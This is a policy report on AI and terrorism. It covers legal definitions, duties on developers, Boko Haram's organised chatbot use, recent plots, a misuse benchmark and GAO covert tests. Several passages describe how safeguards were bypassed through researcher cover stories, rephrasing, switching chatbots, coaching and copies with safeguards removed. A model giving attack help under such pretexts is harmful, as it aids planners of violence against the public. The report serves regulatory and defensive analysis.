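# Regulating AI developers to prevent terrorism: what governments require, propose and could require

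## What AI-enabled terrorism is, and which duties a regulator could impose

AI-enabled terrorism is terrorist activity in which an AI system helps with propaganda, recruitment, financing, planning or weapons. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write in ordinary language. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. Terrorists have used AI for recruitment and attack planning since at least 2023, as Heath (2026) notes in *Closing the Gap*, a comparison of government and company rules. Governments now have to decide what the law should require of model developers, the organisations that train these models and choose how to release them. Any such law first has to define terrorism, and that definition is not fully settled.

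### What counts as terrorism

United Nations members have yet to agree on a treaty that defines terrorism for all countries. *Defining terrorism* (Castillo, 2026), a study for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, draws on the work of Ben Saul, a professor of international law. Saul noted more than a hundred definitions in treaties, national laws and academic works, and extracted a "minimum core" that most of them share. Under this core definition, terrorism is violence or the threat of it, against civilians or other non-combatants, for a political, ideological or religious purpose, and intended to intimidate a population or coerce a government or international organisation. In January 2026 Saul, now the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, called for states to recognise a common definition, according to *When Fighting Terror Threatens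 Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026).

The core definition is adequate for discussing AI rules, but national laws depart from it. Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, sets out the British test in three parts. There must be an act or threat of some gravity, such as serious violence, serious damage to property or serious disruption of an electronic system. It must be designed to influence a government or international organisation, or to intimidate the public or a section of it. Its purpose must be to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

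American federal law has no equivalent of that last requirement. The United States Code's *Chapter 113B—Terrorism* (2017) defines domestic terrorism as crimes dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate or coerce civilians, or to sway a government by intimidation, mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping. This definition can therefore cover an attacker with no cause at all, but it excludes a cyberattack that endangers nobody, which the British definition can cover. No federal provision makes domestic terrorism a crime in itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Terrorism* (2021).

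Axel Rudakubana's murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024 was not terrorism under British law, because prosecutors found no evidence that he acted for a cause, though the judge thought the killings just as serious. Hall (2025), in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, advised against widening the definition of terrorism, because police powers, border searches and speech offences all depend on it, and a wider one could turn people who swap violent war footage into terrorism suspects. Hall suggested a separate offence of planning a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist purpose. Yvette Cooper, as home secretary, promised to "close the gap", according to the BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*.

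In practice, this distinction is hard to draw. Lawfare, an American national-security publication, has pointed out that authorities have struggled for years to classify attackers who mix ideologies, switch between them or express them only vaguely. Hall warns that violence which looks purposeless may still serve a cause, citing 764, an online network that promotes violence and the sexual exploitation of children. *Escape The Void* (Sivignon, 2026) reports that Canada listed 764 and a similar network, Maniac Murder Cult, as terrorist entities in December 2025.

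Two users may ask a chatbot the same questions about the same crowded place, one to advance a cause and the other out of a grudge, and the company may be unable to tell which is which. A duty limited to terrorism would make the company guess at users' motives, which prosecutors often find hard to prove even with seized phones as evidence. A duty covering violence planned for any reason would avoid that guess and still cover terrorists, but it would also cover more people who will never hurt anyone.

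### The chain from developer to user

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) divide the AI industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and argue that a rule works best when lawmakers identify both the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For terrorism, the middle and final stages matter most, and which actor can prevent a given harm depends on how the developer releases the model.

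People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed partner. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with enough computing power can then download, run and alter it. Altering the model can weaken its training to refuse harmful requests, and a private copy sends no record of its use to the developer or anyone else.

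| Actor | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test results before release; with a closed model on its own service, accounts and conversations too | The release, harmful answers and user accounts; almost nothing once others hold an open-weight copy |
| Model host, a website that offers models for download | Who uploads a model and how often people download it | New downloads, though not the use of existing copies |
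| Inference provider, a company that runs models for paying customers | Accounts, payments and, if it scans or keeps them, requests | Single requests or a customer's access |
| Cloud company that rents out servers | The customer, the bill and the computing load, usually not the content | The rental |
| Chatbot service | Conversations and the user's history | Answers and accounts |
| User | Everything, including the intention | The attack |

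One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs ChatGPT. But a small chatbot business may send its users' messages to another company's model. The two companies then see parts of the same conversation, and each may assume that the other is monitoring it.

### An invented case

Suppose a man wants to attack members of the public for a political cause. For three weeks he uses a closed chatbot. Its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts) block some of his requests, but he gets some help by claiming to be a researcher. The company's monitoring flags him, and staff ban his account but tell nobody outside the company. He then finishes his planning with an open-weight model that he runs on a rented server, and kills six people in a conventional attack. A conventional attack uses guns, vehicles,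 knives or ordinary explosives rather than chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The man and the company are fictional, but the attack could happen in any country, and it is terrorism under both the British and American definitions. The case is awkward because each party knew so little. The chatbot company had three weeks of conversations but couldn't see what he did after it banned him. The model host saw only another download, the cloud company saw only a paying customer, and the police knew nothing. Knowledge of real terrorist use of AI is similarly scattered. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, no agency, company or research institute has a complete picture.

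### The duties, in the order they apply

A regulator could require a safety evaluation before a model is released. This is a structured test of what a dangerous user could get from the model, meant to find weaknesses while the developer can still repair the model or hold it back. How dangerous the model is depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with it than with other sources such as web search, so a bad answer in the test does not settle the question by itself. Hall observes that instruction manuals which terrorists once passed around in secret are now widely available online.

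A know-your-customer duty, borrowed from banking, requires a company to verify who its customers are at sign-up and to look into the risky ones. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name and gives investigators a real person to look for, but it would not have revealed what the man intended. Lawmakers could impose the duty on the chatbot company, the cloud company that rented out the server, or both.

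During use, the law can require safeguards, or impose content duties such as preventing a chatbot from producing terrorist material, so that someone planning an attack gets less help from each conversation. The man's cover story would be hard to screen out, because genuine researchers make the same claim in much the same words. A filter strict enough to block every impostor would also block scholars and journalists.

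A company that suspects a user may be planning violence can refer him to the police, who can visit him, search his home or arrest him. A chatbot company can do none of these things. Hall's warning about online threats also applies to referral. Many young people make dreadful boasts online, only a tiny fraction act on them, and no algorithm can reliably tell the attacker from the fantasist. A low threshold for referral would overwhelm the police with reports about fantasists and expose many private conversations, while a high one might have missed this man.

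A company files an incident report to notify a regulator that a model was involved in serious harm or a serious safety failure. The report lets the regulator and other companies fix a weakness before the next attacker finds it. Depending on how the duty is worded, the company might have to report when the researcher story gets past its safeguards, or only after six people are dead.

Conditions on open release apply when a developer publishes a model, but they matter most later, when someone uses a copy outside any service that could monitor them. A regulator might require tests that assume users will remove the safeguards, require a delay, or ban publication of models above some level of danger. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities out of copies that nobody can recall.

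Curl and Rozenshtein offer two considerations for choosing among such measures, which conflict in this case. The first is that rules placed further upstream are blunter. A condition on open release affects everyone who would have used the model, whereas a police referral affects one man. The second is that responsibility should go to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm with the least burden. In the first three weeks, the chatbot company was plainly that party, because it had already singled him out. After the ban no such party existed, which is the best argument for acting upstream despite the bluntness.

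### Why AI safety rules seldom name terrorism

Most AI safety rules focus on models that might harm vast numbers of people by helping someone make a CBRN weapon or mount a major cyberattack, or by escaping human control. The rules define these risks by what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Helping a terrorist obtain a pathogen falls under the biological category, and an evaluator can test for that ability without knowing the user's motive. Naming terrorism would also bring in the dispute over how to define it. Castillo counts vague or overly broad definitions among the most common sources of human rights violations in counter-terrorism.

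A conventional attack that kills six people fits none of these headings. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, argues that the American government and AI industry risk missing the most likely attacks because they are watching for the worst ones. Testing for pathogen risks first is defensible, since one engineered epidemic could kill more people than decades of shootings and bombings, but that is a weak reason to leave out the more common attacks altogether.

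How thoroughly it has been left out is the subject of Heath's comparison, published in August 2026. Among governments, Heath found the following:

- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Terrorism is not a separate risk.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, lists criminal misuse without naming terrorism or violent extremism.
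- The AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology mentions neither terrorism nor radicalisation from violent content.
- A US bill, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, does name terrorism, but it would only oblige intelligence officials to send Congress yearly assessments for six years. Developers would owe nothing under it.

Heath judged that the EU's AI Office is the only one of these bodies with real enforcement power, because it can compel access to models and impose heavy fines. The EU also requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an alert from the authorities, but this rule does little about attack planning in private conversations.

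The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish for severe risks also don't treat terrorism as a separate risk area, though OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of CBRN weapons. All three companies do forbid terrorist use in their terms. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, includes extremism in a test of forbidden content, and Anthropic used extremism as a scenario when testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither company defined extremism. Heath found no similar language in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

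Heath wants regular tests for terrorist misuse, a shared channel for intelligence about it, and permanent staff and funding for the subject inside the public AI institutes. Some of this would benefit Heath's own work. Heath runs a company that turns test results into governance advice, tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant, and wrote the piece for the research arm of an industry forum that the proposals would enlarge. The comparison also covers what documents contain rather than how models behave. A company may block terrorist requests well even if its documents cover them only under a general heading such as violence, and a dedicated heading does not guarantee that it will. Still, a risk that appears in no framework has no threshold, so no finding about it can oblige a developer to delay a release.

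### No global regulator

No international body can impose any of these duties on developers worldwide. Digital Watch's *AI governance takes focus at UN security dialogue* reports that UN member states have set up a Global Dialogue on AI governance, with a first meeting scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue has no power to inspect or fine companies.

The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism launched a practice guide on AI and the prevention of violent extremism on 12 February 2026. According to the United Nations' *PVE Day* announcement, the guide explains how extremists misuse AI and how officials, civil society groups and technology companies might use it responsibly for prevention. An accompanying workbook contains a risk assessment template and a human rights checklist. Heath writes that no other body has published such a guide, and notes that it is voluntary and places no obligation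 on developers.

The industry's own body is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which began in 2017 with four members and had 39 at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic joined that year. Members are free to leave, and X, a founding member, did. The forum's main tool is a database of about 2.4 million hashes, digital fingerprints that let one platform recognise a terrorist video or manifesto that another has found. It also has a procedure for coordinating companies during an attack, which it activated 14 times in 2025.

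GIFCT avoids the problem of defining terrorism in a way that regulators might copy. Its *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* compares 82 official definitions and adopts none of them. GIFCT sorts the material in its database partly by the UN's sanctions list and partly by behaviour, such as recruitment, instruction or a credible threat of imminent attack. It also accepts footage that perpetrators make of mass violence as well as of terrorism.

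The forum offers little help in the invented case, because a fingerprint matches only a file that somebody has seen before, and each planning conversation is new. Heath similarly complains that the database records content rather than signs that a model is being misused. One of the forum's working groups has drawn up best practices on terrorist exploitation of AI products (GIFCT, 2025), but these are also voluntary. A company must meet six criteria to join, including a public ban on terrorist activity, a way for users to report abuse, regular transparency reports and a commitment to human rights. None of the six covers when to tell the police about a dangerous user, so the chatbot company could have banned the man without telling the police and remained a member.

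## What terrorists have done with AI: the Boko Haram interviews and recent plots

The most detailed evidence on real terrorist use of AI comes from Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that emerged in Nigeria in the early 2000s. Unlike the man in the invented case, who worked alone and taught himself, the movement has commanders, foreign trainers and money for subscriptions. Its insurgency has killed about 43,000 people and displaced some 3.1 million around Lake Chad, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's international network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

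On 10 July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a study of how both factions use AI. The title quotes a former commander. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, according to Juelich (2026), *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*.

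Until then, researchers had mostly worked from what such groups posted in online forums and Telegram channels, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). That method mainly turns up propaganda, because groups hide their planning. Juelich had studied the movement for almost a decade, but she told France 24 that people still needed a lot of persuading to talk.

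### Foreign trainers and dedicated units

Foreign jihadists gave AI training in the camps. Former ISWAP members described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters that used a projector and a big screen. The trainers taught commanders how to word requests and get past refusals, and answered questions afterwards. They also supplied laptops with encryption software and VPNs, which disguise where a user is connecting from (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). JAS also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

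Juelich argues that other Islamic State affiliates have probably had similar training, because the organisation spreads technical skills across its provinces. That is plausible, but former members of one movement could not easily confirm it.

Both factions set up AI units behind the front line, with five to 20 people in each, according to ASIS International. Fighters passed their questions up to the unit, which put the questions to a chatbot and sent back advice. Lower-ranking men generally couldn't use the tools themselves. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), leaders limited access to trusted, trained operators to keep oversight. Because a unit has its own devices and payments, it can keep working if it loses any one member.

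How the units handled accounts is the most useful detail for designing duties on AI companies. With help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria, they ran accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms at once, and switched when a company blocked one or when it became risky to use. Fighters who took part in attacks had usually never held an account. The name on the account might belong to someone in another country, so an identity check would have had to catch a facilitator rather than an attacker.

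### What the fighters asked for

Former members named six ordinary commercial chatbots: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. Meta and DeepSeek have also published open-weight models, but mentions of accounts and subscriptions suggest that the units mostly used hosted services rather than private copies.

The fighters used AI at every stage of an operation. Beforehand, they asked for help identifying captured weapons, fixing faults and making explosive devices more powerful. During operations they asked about changing tactics, and afterwards they reviewed what had gone wrong. They also asked about logistics and operational security. One former fighter told Juelich that the group used to send 200 men on an attack and had once lost 60 of them. He said AI helped the group learn that sending 20 sometimes made more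 sense.

Many of these questions would look innocent to the company receiving them. For example, ISWAP fighters asked a chatbot how to jump motorcycles over the army's defensive trenches, and a stunt rider might ask something similar. But in an interview with the news agency AFP, published by eNCA as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said that safeguards should have stopped the requests about explosives and hadn't.

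The motorcycle plan is also the best-documented failure. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. A former member still counted the plan as a success because the next attack crossed the trench. Another fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner, although the trench training still involved plenty of trial and error.

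Chatbots also refused some requests, but former members described these refusals as manageable. They said trained users rephrased the request, offered a cover story, tried another company's chatbot or asked the foreign trainers for help. The trainers made a difference because they helped users get past refusals that might have stopped a novice without a coach.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

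The interviews are recollections by former members, some of whom had reason to exaggerate how modern their old unit was or to play down their own part. Because the factions restricted access, a former fighter may know what the AI unit did only from a commander's account. Nobody has published chat logs showing what the fighters typed and what they got back. When a commander credits AI with a stronger bomb, an experienced bomb-maker who was in the room may deserve part of the credit.

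But members of two rival factions gave similar accounts of trainers and specialist units, which would be odd if one group had invented the story. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to show. The accounts are good evidence that the factions used AI in an organised way, but much weaker evidence of how much difference it made. HSToday reports that the study does not measure the improvement or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

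Juelich nevertheless comes close to that claim in one passage of the report, arguing that improvements in recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communication reinforce one another and together "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks", which no single improvement would have allowed. ASIS International quotes the passage without any estimate of how much of each improvement came from AI, so the argument is better read as a hypothesis about how small gains add up than as a finding.

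The evidence is also dated. According to eNCA, it mostly covers 2023 and 2024, though one former member could speak about 2025. AI companies say their safeguards have improved significantly since then. A study by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, found that major companies' safety commitments had mostly weakened since 2025, though a company can weaken its commitments and still get better at refusing requests for help building bombs. Models have also become far more capable. A terrorist today may therefore find it harder to get past safeguards than the interviews suggest, but gain more by doing so.

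### Plots by individuals and small cells

Regulators can learn little from the Boko Haram interviews about attackers who have no trainer, so researchers have turned to police and court cases. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, documented a marked rise in plots involving commercial AI tools. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, plotters used the tools to learn faster, to research and visualise attacks, and to get interactive, step-by-step guidance. Some of that rise may reflect better detection, because investigators now know to read the chatbot history on a suspect's phone.

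The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published a closer analysis, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, on 28 October 2026. In it, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova compare twelve violent plots that chatbots supported with experts' predictions about misuse. They looked at Europe and North America, where they had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025. They focused on whether AI helped people prepare violence and left out its much more common use for propaganda.

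That choice makes the dataset relevant to the duties discussed here, but it limits the conclusions the data can support. The dataset includes a plot only if somebody discovered the AI use and made it public, so it misses plotters who were never caught or whose phones were never searched. It also has no matching group of plotters who used only search engines, so its twelve cases can't show whether the chatbot users got further.

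The analysis opens with the arrest of a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026. Canadian police suspected him of planning a school attack out of extremist ideology. They alleged that he had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack" but gave no details, so the public cannot tell whether a chatbot gave him a plan, refused to help or only answered a routine question.

Other cases vary just as widely. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that members of an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The attacker who stabbed pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT, according to the Deutsche Welle report *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Before police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail with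 a crossbow at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, he and a chatbot "girlfriend" had discussed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. A British court convicted him of treason, not terrorism. Testing whether models give out weapons instructions would be relevant to the Delhi case but not to the other two.

### What a "linked death" is

The largest public count is a tracker run by Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies to counter terrorist use of their services. It lists more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant". The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body, quotes the tracker's description as covering "terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence", so some cases may fall outside the British definition of terrorism, as the Southport murders did.

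A linked death is a death in an attack whose perpetrator had used AI. The hypothetical attack would add six linked deaths to the total. To show that AI caused them, an investigator would have to establish that the man would have failed, given up or killed fewer people without it, which is seldom possible. He might have found the same information through a search engine a few days later, or he might have dropped the idea because he had no one to discuss it with.

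The total can understate or overstate AI's role. It omits cases that never became public, and trials often reveal what an attacker did long after the event. But as chatbots become as common as search engines, more attackers will have used one for something, so the number of linked deaths will rise even if AI contributes nothing. The tracker is useful as a record of which tools attackers use and what they do with them, but not as an estimate of how many lives regulation could save.

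### Efficiency or transformation

Specialists' main dispute is whether AI changes terrorism or only makes existing terrorism more efficient. Klein takes the second view, calling AI a "force multiplier" that improves tactics groups already have, according to Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and other widely available tools. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

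History supports the sceptics. Terrorists have usually chosen weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. In the 2000s political leaders warned of devastating cyberattacks and of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, while terrorists were learning how to attack with knives and vehicles. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. Better instructions would have removed only one of its obstacles, since making and delivering such a weapon also takes skill and practice.

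Sceptics argue that the information needed for ordinary attacks was already available. A plotter could study a building from his laptop long before chatbots existed. A chatbot does it faster, but it sometimes gets things wrong and may leave a record that investigators can use against him. Easily made propaganda also doesn't bring in recruits by itself, because people become terrorists largely through social ties, and more AI-generated videos have to compete for the same limited attention. Money spent on countering AI-enabled terrorism is also money not spent on other counter-terrorism work, or on countering cybercrime and hostile states, where misuse of AI may do more damage.

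Juelich's interviews contradict one part of the sceptical case. Many analysts had assumed that jihadists were adopting AI slowly and mainly for propaganda, but interviewees described two factions with trainers, budgets and specialist units for AI. The rest of the case still holds, because the insurgents were using bombs, raids and drones before any of them had heard of ChatGPT.

Terrorists' history of using cheap tools also supports an argument against the sceptics. If terrorists prefer tools that are inexpensive, simple and hard to trace, an open-weight model with its safeguards removed suits them very well, because nobody can monitor a private copy. Boko Haram's reliance on commercial subscriptions is some evidence against this, since the factions had technical help and still, as far as the interviews show, chose the convenient product. But they had little reason to look elsewhere while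 workarounds kept succeeding, and stronger safeguards on commercial chatbots would give them one.

"Efficiency" also understates some of what the former fighters described. A group that loses fewer men per raid can raid more often, and a more powerful bomb kills more people without being a new kind of weapon. Juelich told AFP that chatbots added step-by-step instruction and the chance to ask specific questions, beyond what the internet and experienced commanders already offered. That probably matters most to a beginner with nobody else to ask, like the man in the invented case, who had no bomb-makers to turn to as Boko Haram did. Yet there is more evidence of practical benefit to the insurgents than to people like him.

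Legislators can judge a proposed duty by whether it would prevent enough harm to justify its burden, without settling whether AI transforms terrorism. A modest increase in the success of ordinary attacks could justify a light duty, such as keeping records of serious misuse, but it would not justify a ban on open models. The sceptics' evidence counts most against burdensome measures whose justification depends on a kind of catastrophe nobody has yet seen.

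### Consequences for the law

Terrorists' recorded use of AI is mostly conventional, so rules on catastrophic risks would not cover most of what Juelich's interviewees described. Those rules still have a purpose, because some former members said that Boko Haram had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, and Juelich treats their enthusiasm for AI as a warning about chemical and biological weapons. But she told the Washington Examiner that governments and AI companies should concentrate on the "operational middle ground", where AI helps militants with everyday problems.

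Much of this use ran through ordinary commercial chatbots, so companies could have examined the accounts, refused the requests and closed the subscriptions. Duties on chatbot companies are therefore a sensible place to start. They would work less well if each company looked only at single messages, because a question about motorcycles looks harmless unless the company also sees the same user's questions about explosives and army trenches. A law that banned only harmful answers would not cover the motorcycle question, and probably should not.

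Based on how the units worked, Juelich wants developers to test their safeguards against organised users who share methods, receive coaching, try again after a refusal and move between accounts. She also thinks governments should find out which other groups have had the training and share evidence sooner. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can block related accounts as well as the one it catches, and that it works with law enforcement. That addresses part of the problem, but OpenAI cannot block accounts at Google or DeepSeek.

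Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where security-cleared officials and company representatives could share information. A company might report a cluster of suspicious accounts, an intelligence agency might provide the location of a training camp, and a researcher might contribute testimony from someone who had been there. For the factions in Nigeria, this would probably achieve more than a report to the police, who can hardly reach a camp in territory that insurgents control. A police referral suits a suspect with a home address, such as the teenager in Montreal. The mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia has since made the timing of such referrals a political question in Canada.

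No single country can regulate all six of the chatbots that the former members named. Five belong to American companies and one to a Chinese company, and Chow reports that the study has prompted calls for the two governments to act together on terrorist misuse. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich said of the companies. When one chatbot refused a question, the AI units took it to the next, so one company's refusal did not stop them if another's chatbot would answer.

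## Testing whether models help plan attacks: a benchmark and a US government covert test

A regulator can put dangerous questions to one chatbot after another, as Boko Haram's AI units did, and record which ones answer. In 2026 a non-profit, a television network and the US Congress's investigators ran such tests, and most of the chatbots did badly. But the tests measured different things, so a law that requires testing has to specify what the tests must measure.

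### Knowledge, willingness and uplift

A model could do only as much harm as its knowledge allows. A model that reasons like a trained chemist will also have knowledge of explosives, because explosives work through chemical reactions. Evaluators can measure this knowledge by testing the model with its safeguards switched off, or by asking harmless questions that need the same expertise.

Whether a model answers a dangerous request is separate from whether it can answer correctly. It depends on the model's safeguards, how the user words the request and what purpose he gives. Developers can improve safeguards between releases, but they can hardly remove chemistry from a model that chemists pay to use. A model with the relevant knowledge may give an attacker nothing because its safeguards are strong, while a model that lacks the knowledge may answer him with instructions that fail. Weak safeguards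 and dangerous knowledge need different fixes, so a test that combines the two in one score is hard to act on.

Uplift depends on both, and also on what the person could have done anyway. It can be written as a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with web search alone

If 30% of people complete a task with a model and 20% complete it with a search engine, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A model that has the relevant information and provides it can still give almost no uplift if people could find the same information in an evening without it. The definition also needs a deadline. If the trial runs for ten weeks or more, someone who would finish in two weeks with a chatbot and in ten with a search engine counts as a success either way.

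Measuring uplift directly requires a trial with people. Suppose a regulator recruits 150 novices, gives half a model and the other half web search, and sets everyone the same harmless task that uses skills an attacker would need. If nine of the 75 people with the model succeed (12%) and five of the 75 with web search do (6.7%), the gap is about 5 percentage points.

The uncertainty around that gap is large. Its standard error is the square root of (0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 75) + (0.067 × 0.933 ÷ 75), or about 4.7 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, of roughly −4 to +15 points. The model could therefore have slightly lowered people's chances of success, perhaps through confident mistakes, or more than tripled them.

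A developer could truthfully report no significant difference and a critic could truthfully report that the success rate nearly doubled, because the trial was too small to tell either of them much. The regulator would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. Even if exactly five people had succeeded in each group of 75, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −8 to +8 percentage points. A law that treated "no significant difference" as a pass would therefore reward developers for running small trials.

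### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Asking a model questions and grading its answers is far cheaper than running a trial. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reported results from a pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which the organisation built with its own money. It describes the benchmark as the first made specifically for terrorist and extremist misuse. Heath lists two earlier academic exercises, one from West Point in 2024 with 2,250 requests and XGuard in 2025 with 3,840 prompts. Both found that safeguards failed at meaningful rates, but neither was set up to run regularly.

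The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed). Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 types of misuse in the organisation's taxonomy. Testers worded each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be doing research.

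The pilot also compared the models' answers with a web-search baseline. Software ran equivalent searches to gather what a competent person could find from public sources in a comparable time, and each answer's grade reflected how far it went beyond that. By this standard, about a third of the answers gave usable help. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond what was publicly available.

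Models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content. A company that counted these responses as refusals could advertise a refusal rate of 72%, so regulators have good reason to read the whole answer.

Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content of the request stayed the same. Part of that rise is defensible, because scholars do study terrorist methods, and a model that gave them no more help than it gave a self-declared attacker would be a poor research tool. But the model had no evidence that the stated purpose was true, and the man in the invented case got help by making the same kind of unsupported claim.

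Refusal rates also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about some other weapons. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and certain kinds of planning. Developers seem to have trained their models to refuse the questions they expected, which were not always the everyday questions that Juelich's interviewees described.

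Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so publishing a model's parameters did not necessarily lead to a bad score. Two of the 27 models were copies with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of prompts, those two raised the overall compliance rate by about four percentage points. That is too little to change the general finding, but a headline average should exclude such copies or report them separately.

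Tech Against Terrorism describes its figures as a floor, because real users can rephrase a request or try again. That is a fair description of the figures for willingness, since persistence can only get more out of a model. It is less convincing for uplift, because a grader can establish that an answer contains more than a web search would find, but not that a beginner could use it.

In October, a larger round tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, and three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". This rule is strict enough that a model that answers one in 200 mass-casualty requests on average would fail a test containing 300 of them nearly four times out of five.

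A strict standard makes sense where one answer might contribute to many deaths, but it means that the share of models that fail indicates little about how often each one fails. The share also depends on which models the testers chose. They included copies without safeguards, all of which failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). The count also gave a chatbot with a billion users the same weight as a little-known downloadable model. October's three in five and July's one in three are not comparable because the first is a share of models and the second is a share of answers.

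### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

Models in the pilot were asked each question only once, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, asked repeatedly. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested a study of how malicious users could exploit commercial AI, and GAO published it as *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814) on 18 November 2026.

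GAO picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. With advice from experts, it chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once, without telling the developers. Every platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. All four plans named a method and a location, and three suggested a time. In every test, GAO triggered the platform's safeguards and then bypassed them.

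GAO checked whether the plans would work through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts it could check safely. One expert was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO judged all four plans sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Its method is a better check than having a grader compare text with a list of search results, although an attacker with a viable plan would still have to do all the practical work.

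GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but stressed that the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. This claim of uplift is plausible, and the time saved matters because a shorter preparation gives relatives and police less chance to notice anything. But all four tests used a chatbot, and no second team attempted the same job with a search engine, so the "weeks or months" is an estimate. GAO also noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and a professional investigator may be quicker than most plotters.

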